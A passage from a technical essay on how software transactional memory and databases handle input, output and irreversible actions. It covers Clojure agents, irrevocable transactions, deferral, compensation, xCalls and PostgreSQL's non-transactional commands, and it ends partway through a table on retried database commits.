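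Programmers may not bother to mark code with `io!`. In a mailing-list thread about its purpose (Klishin, Baranosky and Kamau, 2013), Klishin explained that it stops people from accidentally using side-effecting code in a transaction. Baranosky replied that he had never used it, though he could imagine doing so in an application with many transactions. He is only one user, but the protection depends on programmers using the mark.

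Clojure also gives the programmer somewhere to put the print. A Clojure agent is a concurrency construct and has nothing to do with AI. It holds a value, and other threads send it functions, which it applies one at a time in the background. Clojure's documentation states that the system holds any function sent during a transaction until the commit, and discards it if the transaction re-runs or aborts. So `log-line` could become:

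```
(def printer (agent nil))
(defn log-line []
  (send-off printer (fn [_] (println "sold"))))
```

Now the program prints "sold" once, after the commit, however many times the transaction ran. Holding an action back until the transaction commits is called deferral. Deferral is more convenient in Clojure than in Haskell, where a programmer returning several actions from a transaction has to combine them by hand or lose all but the last. In Clojure, any function the transaction calls, however deeply nested, can send an action, and the system queues it. The documentation for Akka, a toolkit for concurrent programs in Scala and Java, describes the same arrangement for its own agents. As in Haskell, though, the transaction cannot use the result of a deferred action, because the action has not happened yet.

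In Clojure, a deferred action such as the missile launch can also go ahead on the basis of outdated values. Every transaction reads from a consistent snapshot taken when it starts, so it can't combine an old `n` with a new `k`. But Clojure protects only the refs that a transaction changes, so another thread can raise `k` above `n` after a transaction has read both and sent a launch to an agent. The transaction then commits anyway and the launch goes ahead, whereas Haskell would have run the transaction again. To prevent this, the programmer must remember to call `ensure` on both refs.

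### Trusting the programmer: Scheme 48 and Scala

Scheme 48, another Lisp system, had a form of optimistic transaction called a proposal before Haskell had STM. Harris and colleagues describe it as a subset of their own design. Only the reads and writes that a program makes through special functions such as `provisional-car`, which reads the first element of a pair, go into the log, and `call-ensuring-atomicity` corresponds to Haskell's `atomically`:

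```
(define stock (list 10))

(define (log-line) (display "sold"))
(define (update-stock)
  (provisional-set-car! stock
    (- (provisional-car stock) 1))
  (log-line))
(define (place-order) (update-stock))

(call-ensuring-atomicity place-order)
```

Nothing stops a transaction from calling `log-line`, which prints again on every re-run. Scheme has no static types, so, as Harris and colleagues point out, the system can't guarantee that transactions contain no input or output, or that programmers use the provisional functions only inside transactions. The programmer has to be just as careful about memory. If `update-stock` used the ordinary `set-car!`, the change would bypass the log, and each re-run would take another item out of stock.

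Some Scala libraries look much closer to Haskell. ZIO, for example, separates transactions from general actions by type in the same way. But Scala itself doesn't track effects, so any function may print:

```
def logLine(): Unit = println("sold")

def updateStock(stock: TRef[Int]): STM[Nothing, Unit] =
  stock.update { n => logLine(); n - 1 }

def placeOrder(stock: TRef[Int]): STM[Nothing, Unit] =
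  updateStock(stock)

placeOrder(stock).commit
```

This compiles, and it prints on every run. The library's types prevent a print only if the programmer wrote it as one of the library's own actions. To get the same effect in Haskell, a programmer has to use `unsafePerformIO`, a name that a reviewer can search for. In Scala an ordinary call to `println` is enough, and it may be inside a third-party library that doesn't use ZIO.

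### Why did transactional memory see so little use?

If C++, C# and Java had no good way to keep input and output out of transactions, that might explain why transactional memory never caught on there. Joe Duffy helped start Microsoft's attempt to build it into .NET, the company's platform for C# and other languages. In *A brief retrospective on transactional memory* (2010), he comes close to giving this explanation when he calls input and output the "elephant in the room".

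His team wanted programmers to be able to put `atomic` around any code. Much existing code writes to files, calls the operating system or takes locks, so the team looked for a way to handle each case. They chose to defer console output until the transaction committed. Then they considered a program that prints a question and reads the user's answer in the same transaction. The transaction could not commit without the answer, but the user would not see the question until it committed.

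Compensation, a second action that makes up for the first, ran into a different difficulty. If a transaction creates a Windows event object and then aborts, the system can close the object. But if the object has a name, another thread can find it and start using it before the abort. The team solved many such cases one at a time until, in Duffy's account, the number became overwhelming. Very little .NET code would run inside a transaction apart from collections and pure calculation, and checking programs in advance helped only slightly. Microsoft released the work as a preview, STM.NET, without committing to a product, and it never became part of .NET.

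The rival explanation is that STM is slow. In *Software Transactional Memory: Why Is It Only a Research Toy?*, Cascaval and colleagues (2008) compared programs running on three STM systems, from IBM, Intel and Sun, with the same programs running on one thread without transactions. On a program that groups data points into clusters, IBM's system needed four threads to match the ordinary version. On one that simulates travel bookings, none of the three caught up even with eight. STM systems are slow because they add tens of instructions to each read or write of shared memory. Fetching the data was a negligible part of the work in a transactional read. The paper mentions code that cannot go into a transaction only as one item in a list of complications.

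Their measurements are good evidence that STM was slow, but they can't show that input and output mattered less, because an STM benchmark can only include code that already works inside a transaction. The programs that Duffy's team struggled with would have been excluded.

The history of C++ is a better test, because the 2015 design did allow printing, in synchronized blocks, and compiler writers and programmers mostly ignored the design anyway. Poor speed doesn't seem to fully explain this, since Spear and colleagues wrote after commercial processors had begun to support transactions in hardware, which removes much of the overhead. They set out to reduce the burden on compiler writers, which included the compile-time safety check. The ban may therefore have indirectly lost C++ some users, because compilers needed extra machinery to enforce it.

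The separation that keeps I/O out of Haskell's transactions plausibly also reduces their overhead. If any function might run inside a transaction, the compiler has to prepare every function for it. Duffy describes the unattractive choice between compiling two copies of each function and adding checks to a shared one. Cascaval and colleagues found that automatic instrumentation more than doubled the number of tracked reads in three of their programs, because the compiler could not determine which reads needed tracking. Haskell largely avoids this problem. Harris and colleagues note that most of a Haskell program is pure calculation, which never needs undoing, so the system logs only the fairly rare operations on `TVar`s. In an early test, their transactional channels ran within 10% of the speed of Haskell's existing ones. That was a single comparison on one processor, and the existing channels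 included extra code to survive exceptions, so it proves little about speed in general.

The same separation would have prevented another of Microsoft's problems. Duffy recalls an intern pointing out that a thread could claim an object in a transaction, commit, and then use the object outside any transaction while a second, doomed transaction was still writing to it. The team had missed this for over a year, and he writes that "everything changed" afterwards. Haskell code can't access a `TVar` outside a transaction, so this can't happen there. Duffy came to doubt the decision to allow arbitrary code in transactions, which he notes almost the whole industry apart from Haskell had made. He thinks more limited forms of transactional memory could have been very successful at particular tasks.

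Even a fast system with a perfect ban might have found few users. Duffy's team searched for an application that needed transactional memory and never found a convincing one. The parallel programs he expected to matter most, such as image processing, split into pieces that share almost no data, so their threads have little use for transactions.

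## How can a memory transaction include input and output after all?

Programs often write to a file or call the operating system while holding a lock. *xCalls* (Volos, Tack and colleagues, 2009) cites several studies that found this in existing multithreaded programs. If transactions must not perform input or output, a programmer can't convert such code simply by replacing its locks with transactions. To allow these actions, an STM system can guarantee that the transaction will not abort, delay the action until the commit, or perform the action immediately and undo it if the transaction aborts.

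### Guaranteeing that the transaction will not abort

An irrevocable transaction can launch missiles safely because it never has to run again after the launch. It usually starts as an ordinary transaction, since the system can't know beforehand whether the block will reach the launch. Spear, Michael and Scott (2008), in *Inevitability Mechanisms for Software Transactional Memory*, who call such transactions inevitable, provide a function that makes the switch partway through. In the missile block, the programmer would call it just before the launch:

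```
atomic {
  if (n > k) {
    become_inevitable();
    launch_missiles();
  }
  c = c + 1;
}
```

Spear, Silverman and colleagues, in *Implementing and Exploiting Inevitability in Software Transactional Memory*, a fuller account of the same work, describe what happens during that call:

1. The transaction takes a global token, which only one transaction can hold. If another transaction has the token, this one waits.
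2. It protects everything it has read so far, so that no other transaction can commit a change to those values.
3. It locks every location in its log of writes.
4. It validates its reads. If a value is out of date, the transaction gives up its locks and the token, aborts and starts again. This does no harm, because it has not launched anything yet.
5. If the reads are current, it copies its logged writes into memory. From here on it can't abort.

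The protection in step 2 comes before the validation in step 4 because otherwise another thread could change a value just after the transaction had checked it.

The switch prevents both missile accidents. In the mistaken launch, validation finds that `n` is out of date while the transaction can still abort, and the second run launches nothing. In the double launch, the system gives the irrevocable transaction priority in the conflict over the counter `c`, so the other thread has to wait or start over. Another thread also can't raise `k` above `n` between the launch and the commit, because thread 1 has protected both values.

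A transaction can also abort itself by calling `retry`, so the system must forbid `retry` after an irrevocable action. The transaction can still call `retry` before it becomes irrevocable. For example, a withdrawal can wait until the account has enough money, then become irrevocable and print a receipt.

### Why only one transaction can be irrevocable at a time

Suppose `x` and `y` are both 1. Transaction A reads `x`, prints it and sets `y` to `x + 1`. Transaction B reads `y`, prints it and sets `x` to `y + 1`. Whichever transaction runs first prints 1, and the other prints 2.

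Now suppose both transactions are irrevocable and run at the same time. Both read 1 and print 1, which could not happen if they ran one after the other in either order. Since A printed the old `x`, A must come before B's write to `x`, and since B printed the old `y`, B must come before A's write to `y`. If each transaction waits for the other to finish before it writes, they wait forever. Aborting one would end the deadlock, but the system has guaranteed that it will not abort either.

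Suppose there is a single token and A gets it first. B has already read `y` = 1 but must wait to print. A prints 1, sets `y` to 2, commits and returns the token. B then takes the token, validates its reads and finds that `y` has changed, so it starts again and prints 2.

If the system knew in advance that two transactions would touch different data, it could let both be irrevocable. Spear and colleagues mention that a compiler may be able to establish this in some restricted cases, but in general nobody knows which data a transaction will touch until it runs.

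### What the guarantee costs other transactions

Ordinary transactions don't need the token, so they may be able to run at the same time as the irrevocable one. In most early designs, though, they couldn't commit until the irrevocable transaction had finished. Blundell, Lewis and Martin (2006), in *Unrestricted Transactional Memory*, proposed hardware without this restriction. According to Spear and colleagues, the design relies on the mechanism that keeps processors' caches consistent, which can already detect when one transaction writes something another has read. Transactions that don't conflict with the irrevocable one can therefore commit while it is still running.

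In software, the answer depends on how the system protects the irrevocable transaction's reads. Spear and colleagues compared six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How it protects the reads | Ordinary transactions that can commit meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Global read/write lock | lets running transactions finish and blocks new ones | none |
| Global write lock | stops all other transactions from committing writes | those that only read |
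| Global write lock with a fence | does the same, but first waits for all running transactions to end | those that only read |
| Writer drain | does the same, but first waits only for transactions that are committing writes | those that only read |
| Read locks | locks each location the transaction reads | those that only read, and those that write elsewhere |
| Read filter | records the locations in a small shared summary, which writers must check | the same, apart from false alarms |

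Welc, Saha and Adl-Tabatabai (2008), in *Irrevocable Transactions and Their Applications*, developed the read locks independently. They also suggest making a transaction irrevocable when its actions could be undone, but only with a lot of work.

Spear and colleagues tested the six methods on a machine with 32 processors. When no transaction was irrevocable, supporting the option slowed programs by at most about 10%, except with the writer drain, where every writing transaction updates the same counter. They then had one thread run all its transactions irrevocably while the others read shared data and wrote to their own data. With read locks or a large enough filter, the program ran only slightly slower than on a system with no irrevocable transactions, and it kept getting faster as they added threads. With the plain global write lock, adding threads did not make it faster. The smallest filter,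 64 bits, raised so many false alarms that it performed far worse than the larger ones.

Cruder mechanisms can work better than more precise ones. An irrevocable transaction doesn't have to prepare for an abort, so under some of the cruder mechanisms it can skip the bookkeeping for its reads and run faster than an ordinary transaction. In a graphical game with 500 moving objects, drawing the scene in irrevocable transactions raised the frame rate by 25% with the writer drain or the plain global write lock. With the global read/write lock, the frame rate fell sharply because the drawing thread had to wait before each of its many short transactions.

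A transaction may call a library that the STM compiler has not processed, so the system can't see what the library reads and writes. If nobody can predict the library's writes, the system has to use the crudest mechanism, the global read/write lock, which stops everything else. This is a serious restriction because calls to such libraries are one of the main reasons for wanting irrevocable transactions.

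The tests on the 32-processor machine also somewhat overstate how well the approach performs. Only one thread ever requested the token, so the tests measured how much an irrevocable transaction slows down ordinary ones, but not how long several irrevocable transactions would wait for each other.

In return, an irrevocable transaction can do things that a ban makes impossible. Duffy's team at Microsoft could not find a way to print a question and read the user's answer in one transaction. An irrevocable transaction can do both, but it keeps the token until the user answers. Under the global read/write lock, every other transaction in the program would have to wait until then.

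An irrevocable transaction can also print shared data piece by piece without letting the data change in between. Suppose a set contains 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a transaction prints its members one at a time. Some systems commit before each output and start a new transaction after it. Once the thread has printed 1 and 3, another thread could empty the set and add 6 and 8, which the first thread would then print. The screen would show 1, 3, 6, 8, a set that never existed. Spear and colleagues use a similar example to argue that irrevocability means programmers don't have to work out which conditions must still hold after each interruption.

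### Holding the action back until the commit

With deferral, the system never has to undo an external action after a conflict, because it performs the action only when the transaction is certain to succeed. In *Architectural Semantics for Practical Transactional Memory*, McDonald, Chung and colleagues designed a general form of deferral for hardware transactions, called commit handlers. During a transaction, the program can register any number of functions along with their arguments, whereas adding a second action with Haskell's `afterCommit` silently discards the first. The commit consists of two instructions. The first validates the transaction's reads, after which no conflict over anything it has read or written can force it to abort. The handlers then run in the order the program registered them, and the second instruction makes the transaction's writes visible to other threads. To print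 "sold", the program puts the text in a buffer and registers a handler that sends the buffer to the screen.

The handlers run before the final instruction, so one of them can still abort the transaction, for example if the disk is full. But an earlier handler may already have sent an email, and the abort would not undo that.

Haskell's returned actions and Clojure's agents run after the commit, and in the gap before they run, the second thread in the shop with the $40 charge could confirm the payment too early. Zhou, Luchangco and Spear (2017), in *Extending Transactional Memory with Atomic Deferral*, close this gap with locks. The programmer marks the order as deferrable, which gives it a hidden lock, and names it when deferring the charge:

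```
atomic {
  order.set_status(PAID);
  atomic_defer(charge_card, order);
}
```

The call to `atomic_defer` takes the order's lock as part of the transaction and adds `charge_card` to a list. After the transaction commits, the thread runs `charge_card` while still holding the lock. Every function that reads or changes the order checks this lock first, so if the second thread tries to read the status now, it has to wait. If the bank refuses the card, `charge_card` can set the status back to unpaid before the thread releases the lock. The second thread then reads "unpaid" and sends nothing.

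To other transactions, the change of status and the charge look like a single step. Zhou and colleagues justify this by comparing it to two-phase locking, a database technique in which a transaction takes all the locks it needs before it releases any. The transaction acts like one big lock that the thread releases at the commit. By then, the thread has taken the locks for all its deferred actions, and it releases each one only after the actions that need it have finished. The thread therefore takes every lock before releasing any, which is known to make a group of operations appear indivisible.

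The same lock would fix the Haskell example, where the balances printed in the wrong order. If each thread defers its print and names the account as the object to lock, the thread that raises the balance to 150 can't access the account until the other thread has printed 120.

Atomic deferral requires the programmer to name every shared object the deferred function uses. If one is missing, another thread can change it while the function is running. The function also sees any changes the transaction makes after the call to `atomic_defer`, so a programmer who wants to log a variable's value at the time of the call should build the text inside the transaction and defer only the printing. The locks don't protect against crashes, which can still destroy the pending charge, as in Haskell.

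Zhou and colleagues measured the gain from deferral using the transactions in GCC, a C and C++ compiler, where an irrevocable transaction stops all others. Their test program opened a file, read its length and added some text, a million times in all. When all threads used the same file, deferral was slower than irrevocable transactions, because supporting aborts added overhead and no work could run in parallel to offset it. With four files, deferral scaled about as well as giving each file its own lock, while irrevocable transactions gained nothing from the extra files.

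They also tested dedup, a benchmark program that compresses data. Earlier researchers had replaced its locks with transactions and found that it no longer ran faster with more threads. Deferring the file output removed the delays caused by irrevocability, but the program still scaled poorly until Zhou and colleagues deferred the compression as well. On a 36-core machine, the result was about ten times as fast as the original transactional version and as fast as the version with locks. Some of that improvement came from moving the compression, a long calculation, out of the transaction rather than from deferring the output.

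### Output that can wait and answers that cannot

A transaction can defer `print("sold")` because nothing later in the block depends on it. A request for information is different. Suppose an order asks an outside service to reserve an item in whichever warehouse has one, and then lowers the stock count of that warehouse:

```
atomic {
  w = reserve_item(item);
  stock[w] = stock[w] - 1;
}
```

The second line needs `w`, so the transaction can't commit until it has the answer. But if the system defers the reservation, it won't send the request until the transaction commits. An agent that needs a tool's reply to choose its next step would be in the same position if the software around it held back the call until the plan was complete.

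A programmer can sometimes avoid this by moving everything that depends on the answer into the deferred function. With atomic deferral, that works for recording a card payment's confirmation number, because the function already holds the lock on the order and can write the number there. For the warehouse, the programmer would have to lock the stock of every warehouse in advance, since nobody knows which one the service will choose. The deferred function also runs outside the transaction, so the system can't roll back its steps if one fails. Zhou and colleagues write that if the result of an action has to influence later operations in the transaction, "irrevocability is the only known solution".

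Some requests, such as asking for the size of a file, have no effect on the outside world. A transaction can make these immediately and repeat them in every run, so it doesn't have to defer them or become irrevocable. The answer may go out of date before the commit, though, and the STM system can't validate it as it would a value in memory. The hard case is a request that, like the reservation, both changes something and returns an answer the transaction needs.

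### Performing the action and undoing it after an abort

If the reservation service also offers a cancellation, the transaction could make the reservation at once, use the answer, and cancel the reservation if it has to abort. Databases use this technique, called compensation, in long sequences of steps called sagas. For memory transactions, McDonald and colleagues provide handlers that run when a conflict forces an abort. A transaction that reads from a file does so immediately and registers a handler that restores the old file position.

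These handlers run in reverse order, starting with the one the program registered last. Suppose a transaction renames the file `report` to `old` and then creates a new, empty `report`. To undo this, the system has to delete the new file and then rename `old` back to `report`. In the opposite order, the rename would replace the new file with the original, and the deletion would then destroy the original.

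Until the transaction commits, the system may still undo an action that has already happened, so it also has to stop other threads from relying on that action. Duffy's team ran into this problem with the named Windows event. The system can lock the resource until the transaction ends, but it can't lock what a person has already read or what another company's computer has already received.

The undo can also fail. Suppose a file on a network server contains a balance of 100. A transaction reads the balance, writes 70 to deduct a payment of 30, and then has to abort because of a conflict. The system tries to write 100 back, but the network connection has just gone down. If the connection returns and the system reruns the transaction as usual, it reads 70 and writes 40, so the customer has paid twice. Rerunning a transaction is safe only if the first run left nothing behind, and a failed undo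 can't ensure that.

Volos and colleagues distinguish temporary causes of failed compensation, such as a shortage of memory, from lasting ones, where something has changed since the original action. Databases often respond by repeating the compensation or alerting an administrator. Volos and colleagues think either response would make ordinary software unreliable if applied to operating system calls, and that the program itself should be notified of the failure and handle it.

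### Combining the three in xCalls

Volos and colleagues object to relying on any one approach alone. If a transaction defers two actions, the first may succeed and the second fail, because the operating system may not be able to guarantee both. Undoing an action can fail. Irrevocable transactions have to run one at a time, and they can't abort themselves to recover from an error.

Their system, xCalls, is a set of replacements for common operating system calls. Inside a transaction, the programmer writes `x_read` instead of `read`, for example. Each replacement performs its action "as early as possible, but no earlier". A call that the system can reverse runs immediately, so that the program learns of any error while it can still respond. A call that it can't reverse waits for the commit. The design sorts calls into six groups:

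| Kind of call | Example | During the transaction | At commit | After an abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects | ask for a file's details | run | nothing | nothing |
| Read from a file | `read` | run | nothing | move the file position back |
| Read that uses up data | receive from a network connection | run and keep a copy | nothing | offer the copy to the next reader |
| Reversible write | write to a file | run and save the old content | nothing | restore the old content |
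| Irreversible output | send over a network connection | store in a buffer | send | nothing |
| Neither reversible nor deferrable | `ioctl`, which controls devices | make the transaction irrevocable, then run | nothing | cannot happen |

Reading input uses it up, which is a problem if the transaction then aborts. Haskell avoids this problem by banning `getChar` from transactions, while xCalls solves it with a buffer. If a transaction reads a user's `y` and then aborts, xCalls keeps the `y` in the buffer, and the next read takes it from there. Deleting a file is irreversible, so `x_unlink` deletes the file only when the transaction commits. When `x_create` creates a file over an existing one, it first gives the old file a temporary name, then deletes it at the commit or renames it back after an abort.

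To hide unfinished changes, each transaction locks the file or connection it uses until it commits or aborts. If two transactions each need a lock that the other holds, one aborts and releases its locks. The locks work only within one program, so a separate program can read a line as soon as a transaction writes it to a file, even if an abort later removes the line. However, the system requires no changes to the operating system.

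When a deferred action or an undo fails, xCalls puts an error code in a variable that the program supplies. The program can also tell the system not to rerun a transaction after a failed undo. In the example of the balance on the server, this would prevent the second withdrawal, and code after the transaction could check for the failed undo and cancel the request, but neither step would restore the 100. If one of two deferred actions fails, the program gets the error code only after the transaction has committed, and the other action may have succeeded. xCalls therefore addresses its paper's objections to deferral and undoing by reporting the failures, and the programmer has to write the repair. Atomic deferral has an advantage because the deferred function can make the repair before other threads see the result.

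In the three programs that Volos and colleagues converted, handling a failed undo was fairly easy. The DNS server BIND, which looks up internet addresses, ignored failures in undoing its log entries, much as the original program ignored errors in writing them. The media player XMMS tried the undo again and, if that failed too, stopped playing the song. A program that handles payments would need to treat a failed undo more strictly.

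### How much does xCalls cover?

Volos and colleagues sorted all 284 Linux system calls by how a transaction must handle them. 88 calls only read information, 66 can be delayed until the transaction commits, and 97 can be undone by another call. The other 33 require an irrevocable transaction, and none of the three programs made any of those 33 calls inside a transaction.

This is encouraging for programs that mostly work with files, but the count is less informative about programs that communicate with other computers. It counts sending and receiving as separate calls, both of which xCalls supports. A payment usually needs both, because the program sends a request and then receives the bank's answer. Inside one transaction, xCalls would hold the request in a buffer, and the program would wait for an answer to a request that the bank had not received. Volos and colleagues acknowledge that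 deferred sending prevents two-way communication. The payment transaction would have to be irrevocable, even though neither of its calls is on the list of 33.

For their benchmarks, they compared each program's original locks with two transactional versions, one that used xCalls and one that relied on the irrevocable transactions in Intel's experimental STM compiler. The figures give performance as a percentage of the version with locks:

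| Program and test | Threads | Irrevocable transactions | xCalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley DB (a database), test of its locking | 15 | 38% | 116% |
| Berkeley DB, TPC-C (a standard database benchmark) | 15 | 30% | 54% |
| BIND, answering queries | 14 | 139% | 170% |
| XMMS, playing a song | 2 | 99% | 96% |

xCalls did better in all three tests with many threads. In these tests, unlike those that Spear and colleagues ran on the 32-processor machine, many threads wanted to do input or output at the same time. BIND wrote a line to its log for every query, so with irrevocable transactions the threads kept having to wait for each other. Intel's version used a single global lock for irrevocable transactions, and a more precise mechanism, such as read locks, would probably have narrowed the gap by letting ordinary transactions continue. But two transactions that both needed to write to the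 log would still have had to take turns.

The 170% figure overstates how well xCalls compares with locks. Volos and colleagues chose an old version of BIND that was known to make poor use of many processors, so there was a lot to improve. In TPC-C, xCalls reached only about half the speed of locks, mainly because of the STM system. Berkeley DB spent 33 milliseconds per database transaction in Intel's STM software, while the version with locks spent only 23 milliseconds running all of its own code. Allowing input and output in transactions doesn't remove the overhead that Cascaval and colleagues had measured a year earlier.

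With one thread, xCalls was slower than irrevocable transactions at reading, writing and opening files, because it has to take locks and often copy data. Overwriting part of a file was the slowest, since the system must read the old content before writing the new. Opening files stayed slower even with 16 threads, because `x_open` briefly takes a lock that all threads share. When Volos and colleagues removed that lock as an experiment, `x_open` ran almost as fast as the ordinary call.

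The three approaches differ in which actions they can handle as well as in speed:

| Answer | What it can handle | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable transaction | almost any action, including a request whose answer the transaction needs | only one can run at a time, and other transactions may have to wait | the program can't back out if a later step goes wrong, and a crash can still interrupt it |
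| Deferral | output whose result the rest of the transaction doesn't need | the program learns of errors late, and with atomic deferral other threads wait for the objects it names | an action fails after others have taken effect, or a crash prevents it from running |
| Undoing after an abort | actions that the program can reverse, including some whose answers it needs | the system has to save old data and keep other threads away from the change | the undo fails, or somebody outside the program has already acted on the change |

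## How do databases treat actions that cannot be rolled back?

Databases have the same problem as memory transactions, but their committed changes must also survive a crash, unlike changes to Haskell's shared variables. Database designers therefore had to decide what happens to a payment or a message if the machine stops just before, during or just after it.

### Gray's three kinds of action

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, a paper from the computer maker Tandem, divided the actions in a transaction by what the system must do about them after an abort or a crash:

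| Kind | What the system must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | nothing, since leftovers do no harm | writing to a temporary file |
| Protected | undo it after an abort, and redo it if a crash destroys the result | changing a database record |
| Real | avoid doing it too early, since nobody can undo it | dispensing cash, moving part of an airplane's wing |

"Real action" is another term for an irrevocable action. Gray counts a commit as one, because only another transaction can correct a mistake in a committed transaction. For example, if a company underpays an employee, it runs a second transaction to pay the rest.

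For protected actions, the system keeps a log on disk with the old and new value of each record it changes. Gray compares the log to the ball of string that Theseus unwound on his way into the Labyrinth and followed back out. The string let him undo his walk but not his killing of the Minotaur.

Real actions go into the log too, but the system only writes them down and does not perform them until the transaction has committed. Suppose a customer with 100 in an account withdraws 60 from a cash machine:

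1. The transaction lowers the balance to 40, and the system logs the old and new values.
2. The transaction asks for the cash. The system logs "dispense 60, request 17" and dispenses nothing.
3. The system writes a commit record to the log. The transaction has now committed.
4. The system reads request 17 from the log and sends it to the cash machine, which pays out.

If the transaction aborts before step 3, the system restores the balance to 100 and ignores the request. If the power fails between steps 3 and 4, the system finds both the commit record and the request when it restarts, and the customer still gets the money. This defers the action, as Haskell's returned actions do, but the pending action is on disk and so survives the crash.

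The power may also fail after the machine has paid out but before the system has recorded the payment. After the restart, the system sends request 17 again. Gray gives each deferred action a name, such as a sequence number, so that the receiver can recognise and discard duplicates. An idempotency key serves the same purpose. This works only if the cash machine still has the number 17 stored. If the same power cut wipes the machine's memory, it will pay twice.

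Recovery needs similar care, because a second crash can interrupt it. If the power fails again while the system is redoing a list of changes, it will start the list from the top. Gray therefore gives the stored data version numbers. Before redoing a change, the system checks the version and skips the change if the data already includes it.

### When output may leave the machine

The same question comes up for programs that don't use transactions, such as a long calculation spread over several computers. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues sort the ways of recovering such a program after a crash into two families. One relies only on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the program's state, and the other also logs what happened between checkpoints.

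Suppose a program saves a checkpoint at 12:00. At 12:03 it receives two invoices, at 12:05 it prints a cheque for the first, and at 12:06 it crashes. Rolling back to the checkpoint can return every computer in the system to its 12:00 state, but it can't undo the printed cheque. The restarted program has no record of the invoices or the cheque. This time the invoices may arrive in the opposite order, and the program may print a different cheque.

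Before the program prints anything, the system must therefore make sure it can always return to the state that produced the output. Researchers call this the output commit problem. The obvious solution is to save a checkpoint before every output, but this adds a lot of overhead when output is frequent, especially if several computers have to save their states together.

Logging can have less overhead. The system records each message the program receives, and after a crash it restores the 12:00 checkpoint and replays the messages in their original order until the program is back in its 12:05 state. If the system writes each message to disk before the program acts on it, the program runs more slowly but can print without further delay. If it writes messages in batches, the program runs faster, but each output has to wait until all the messages received before it are on disk.

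Replay requires the program to do the same thing again when it gets the same messages in the same order. STM can re-execute a transaction without this requirement because the first run left no effects that the second could conflict with. Once the system has sent a cheque, any second run must match the first.

Databases make the same trade between speed and safe output. PostgreSQL normally reports a commit as successful only after its log has reached the disk, but a faster mode reports success slightly earlier. Crunchy Data's *Asynchronous Commit*, a copy of the relevant part of the PostgreSQL manual, advises against this mode for programs that will act outside the database on the assumption that the change is permanent. The manual's example is a bank recording a withdrawal from a cash machine. If the server crashed after reporting success but before the log reached the disk, the customer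 would have the cash and the account would still show the old balance.

### What PostgreSQL refuses to do in a transaction

When a PostgreSQL transaction aborts, any tables it created disappear, along with its changes to records. In *CREATE/DROP ROLE transactional*, a mailing-list reply, PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane (2023) says that commands that define structures such as tables and user accounts are transactional unless documented otherwise on their manual pages. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, estimates that at least 90% of these commands work normally in a transaction.

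`CREATE DATABASE` is one of the exceptions. If a program tries to run it inside a transaction, the server returns an error and creates nothing. Sankar asked the developers why in *Allowing create database within transaction block*. Lane replied that creating a database copies a whole tree of files, and dropping one deletes such a tree. The server's log has no detailed record of either operation, so the server can't use it to undo them if the transaction aborts.

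Lane thought the developers could probably lift the restriction. The server could record that it should delete the new files if the transaction aborted, or delete the old ones only once it committed. It already does this for tables, so dropping a table is another case of deferral. He found the idea "a bit scary", though, because nothing may raise an error at that stage of a commit, and a failed deletion could leave many useless files on the disk. In his view, the benefit had not seemed worth the effort. Whether a system can undo an action therefore depends partly on how much work its designers are willing to do.

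*BUG #17434* (2022), a report to the PostgreSQL developers, describes a way around the refusal. The reporter got the server to run one of these commands in a transaction with other commands, and the transaction then aborted. Afterwards the server still listed a database called `test0`, but nobody could connect to it because its files were missing. Apparently the abort restored the database's entry in the list, which is an ordinary record, but could not restore the files.

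After the discussion of that bug, Lane documented a guarantee in a comment on the code that performs the check. If a command passes the check and then finishes without an error, the server will commit its results immediately. Such a command is a little like an irrevocable transaction with only one step, since no later command can force it to abort, although a crash still can. According to a comment in PostgreSQL's source code, the server copies all the files for a new database before it commits, so a crash between the copying and the commit leaves files that belong to no database. The server writes the commit record to disk right away to keep that gap as short as possible.

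Some commands are irrevocable only with certain options. `CREATE SUBSCRIPTION` sets up one server to receive a stream of changes from another. By default it also creates a replication slot, which tracks the changes the receiver still needs. The slot is on the sending server, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE SUBSCRIPTION*, so an abort on the receiving server cannot remove it. PostgreSQL's *Disallow CREATE/DROP SUBSCRIPTION in transaction block* introduced the restriction because creating the slot "cannot be rolled back". The restriction does not apply if the programmer creates the slot separately and turns off slot creation in the command. The server therefore has to check a command's options as well as its name before allowing it in a transaction block.

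### Numbers that PostgreSQL does not take back

Shops often number their orders with a sequence, a counter that gives out 1041, 1042, 1043 and so on through the `nextval` function. If a transaction takes 1042 and then aborts, PostgreSQL removes the order but does not put the number back, so the next order is 1043 and no order is numbered 1042.

A user complained in 2025 that a failed command should leave no effects. Lane (2025), in *BUG #19036*, conceded that this behavior could be called a design error but said that it would not change. If an abort returned a number to its sequence, each transaction that wanted a number would have to wait for the previous one to finish, because the earlier number might still be returned. Two transactions that used two sequences in opposite orders could wait for each other forever. In Gray's terms, the developers chose to make taking a number an unprotected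 action, because a gap in the numbering does little harm and preventing it would delay other transactions.

The gap in the sequence is harmless only as long as the number stays in the database. PostgreSQL's manual page *Sequence Manipulation Functions* advises programmers to commit the call to `nextval` before they use its result for any lasting purpose outside the database, which is the output commit rule applied to a single number. Suppose a program takes 1042 and prints it on a parcel label, and the server then crashes before the transaction commits. The counter's new state may not have reached the disk, so after the restart the server may issue 1042 again, and two customers' parcels would carry the same number.

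### Libraries that run the programmer's function again

A PostgreSQL application normally has to run an aborted transaction again by itself. Google's Spanner, CockroachDB and Apple's FoundationDB, three databases that spread their data over many machines, supply client libraries that can do it automatically. The programmer puts the transaction in a function and hands the function to the library. In simplified form:

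```
def place_order(tx):
    stock = tx.read("jackets")
    tx.write("jackets", stock - 1)
    send_email("Your jacket is on its way")

db.run(place_order)
```

If another transaction changes the stock and forces an abort, the library calls `place_order` again, just as an STM system reruns an `atomic` block, and `place_order` sends the email again. The documentation for Spanner's Go library warns that the library may call the function several times. The documentation for CockroachDB's Go library asks that the function have no side effects outside the database. FoundationDB's guide asks programmers to make transactions idempotent where a repeat could do damage. These libraries cannot stop the function from sending an email, just as ZIO cannot stop a `println`.

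FoundationDB asks for idempotence because of a hazard that memory transactions don't have. An STM system and the program it serves run in the same process, so the program always finds out whether its transaction committed, unless the whole process dies. A database is usually on another machine. Suppose a program deposits 50 into an account that holds 100:

| Step | Program | Database | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
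| 1 | asks to commit a balance of 150 | | 100 |
| 2 | | commits | 150 |
| 3 | | sends its reply, which the network loses | 150 |
| 4 | gives up waiting | | 150 |
| 5 | runs the function again, reads 150, asks to commit 200 | | 150 |
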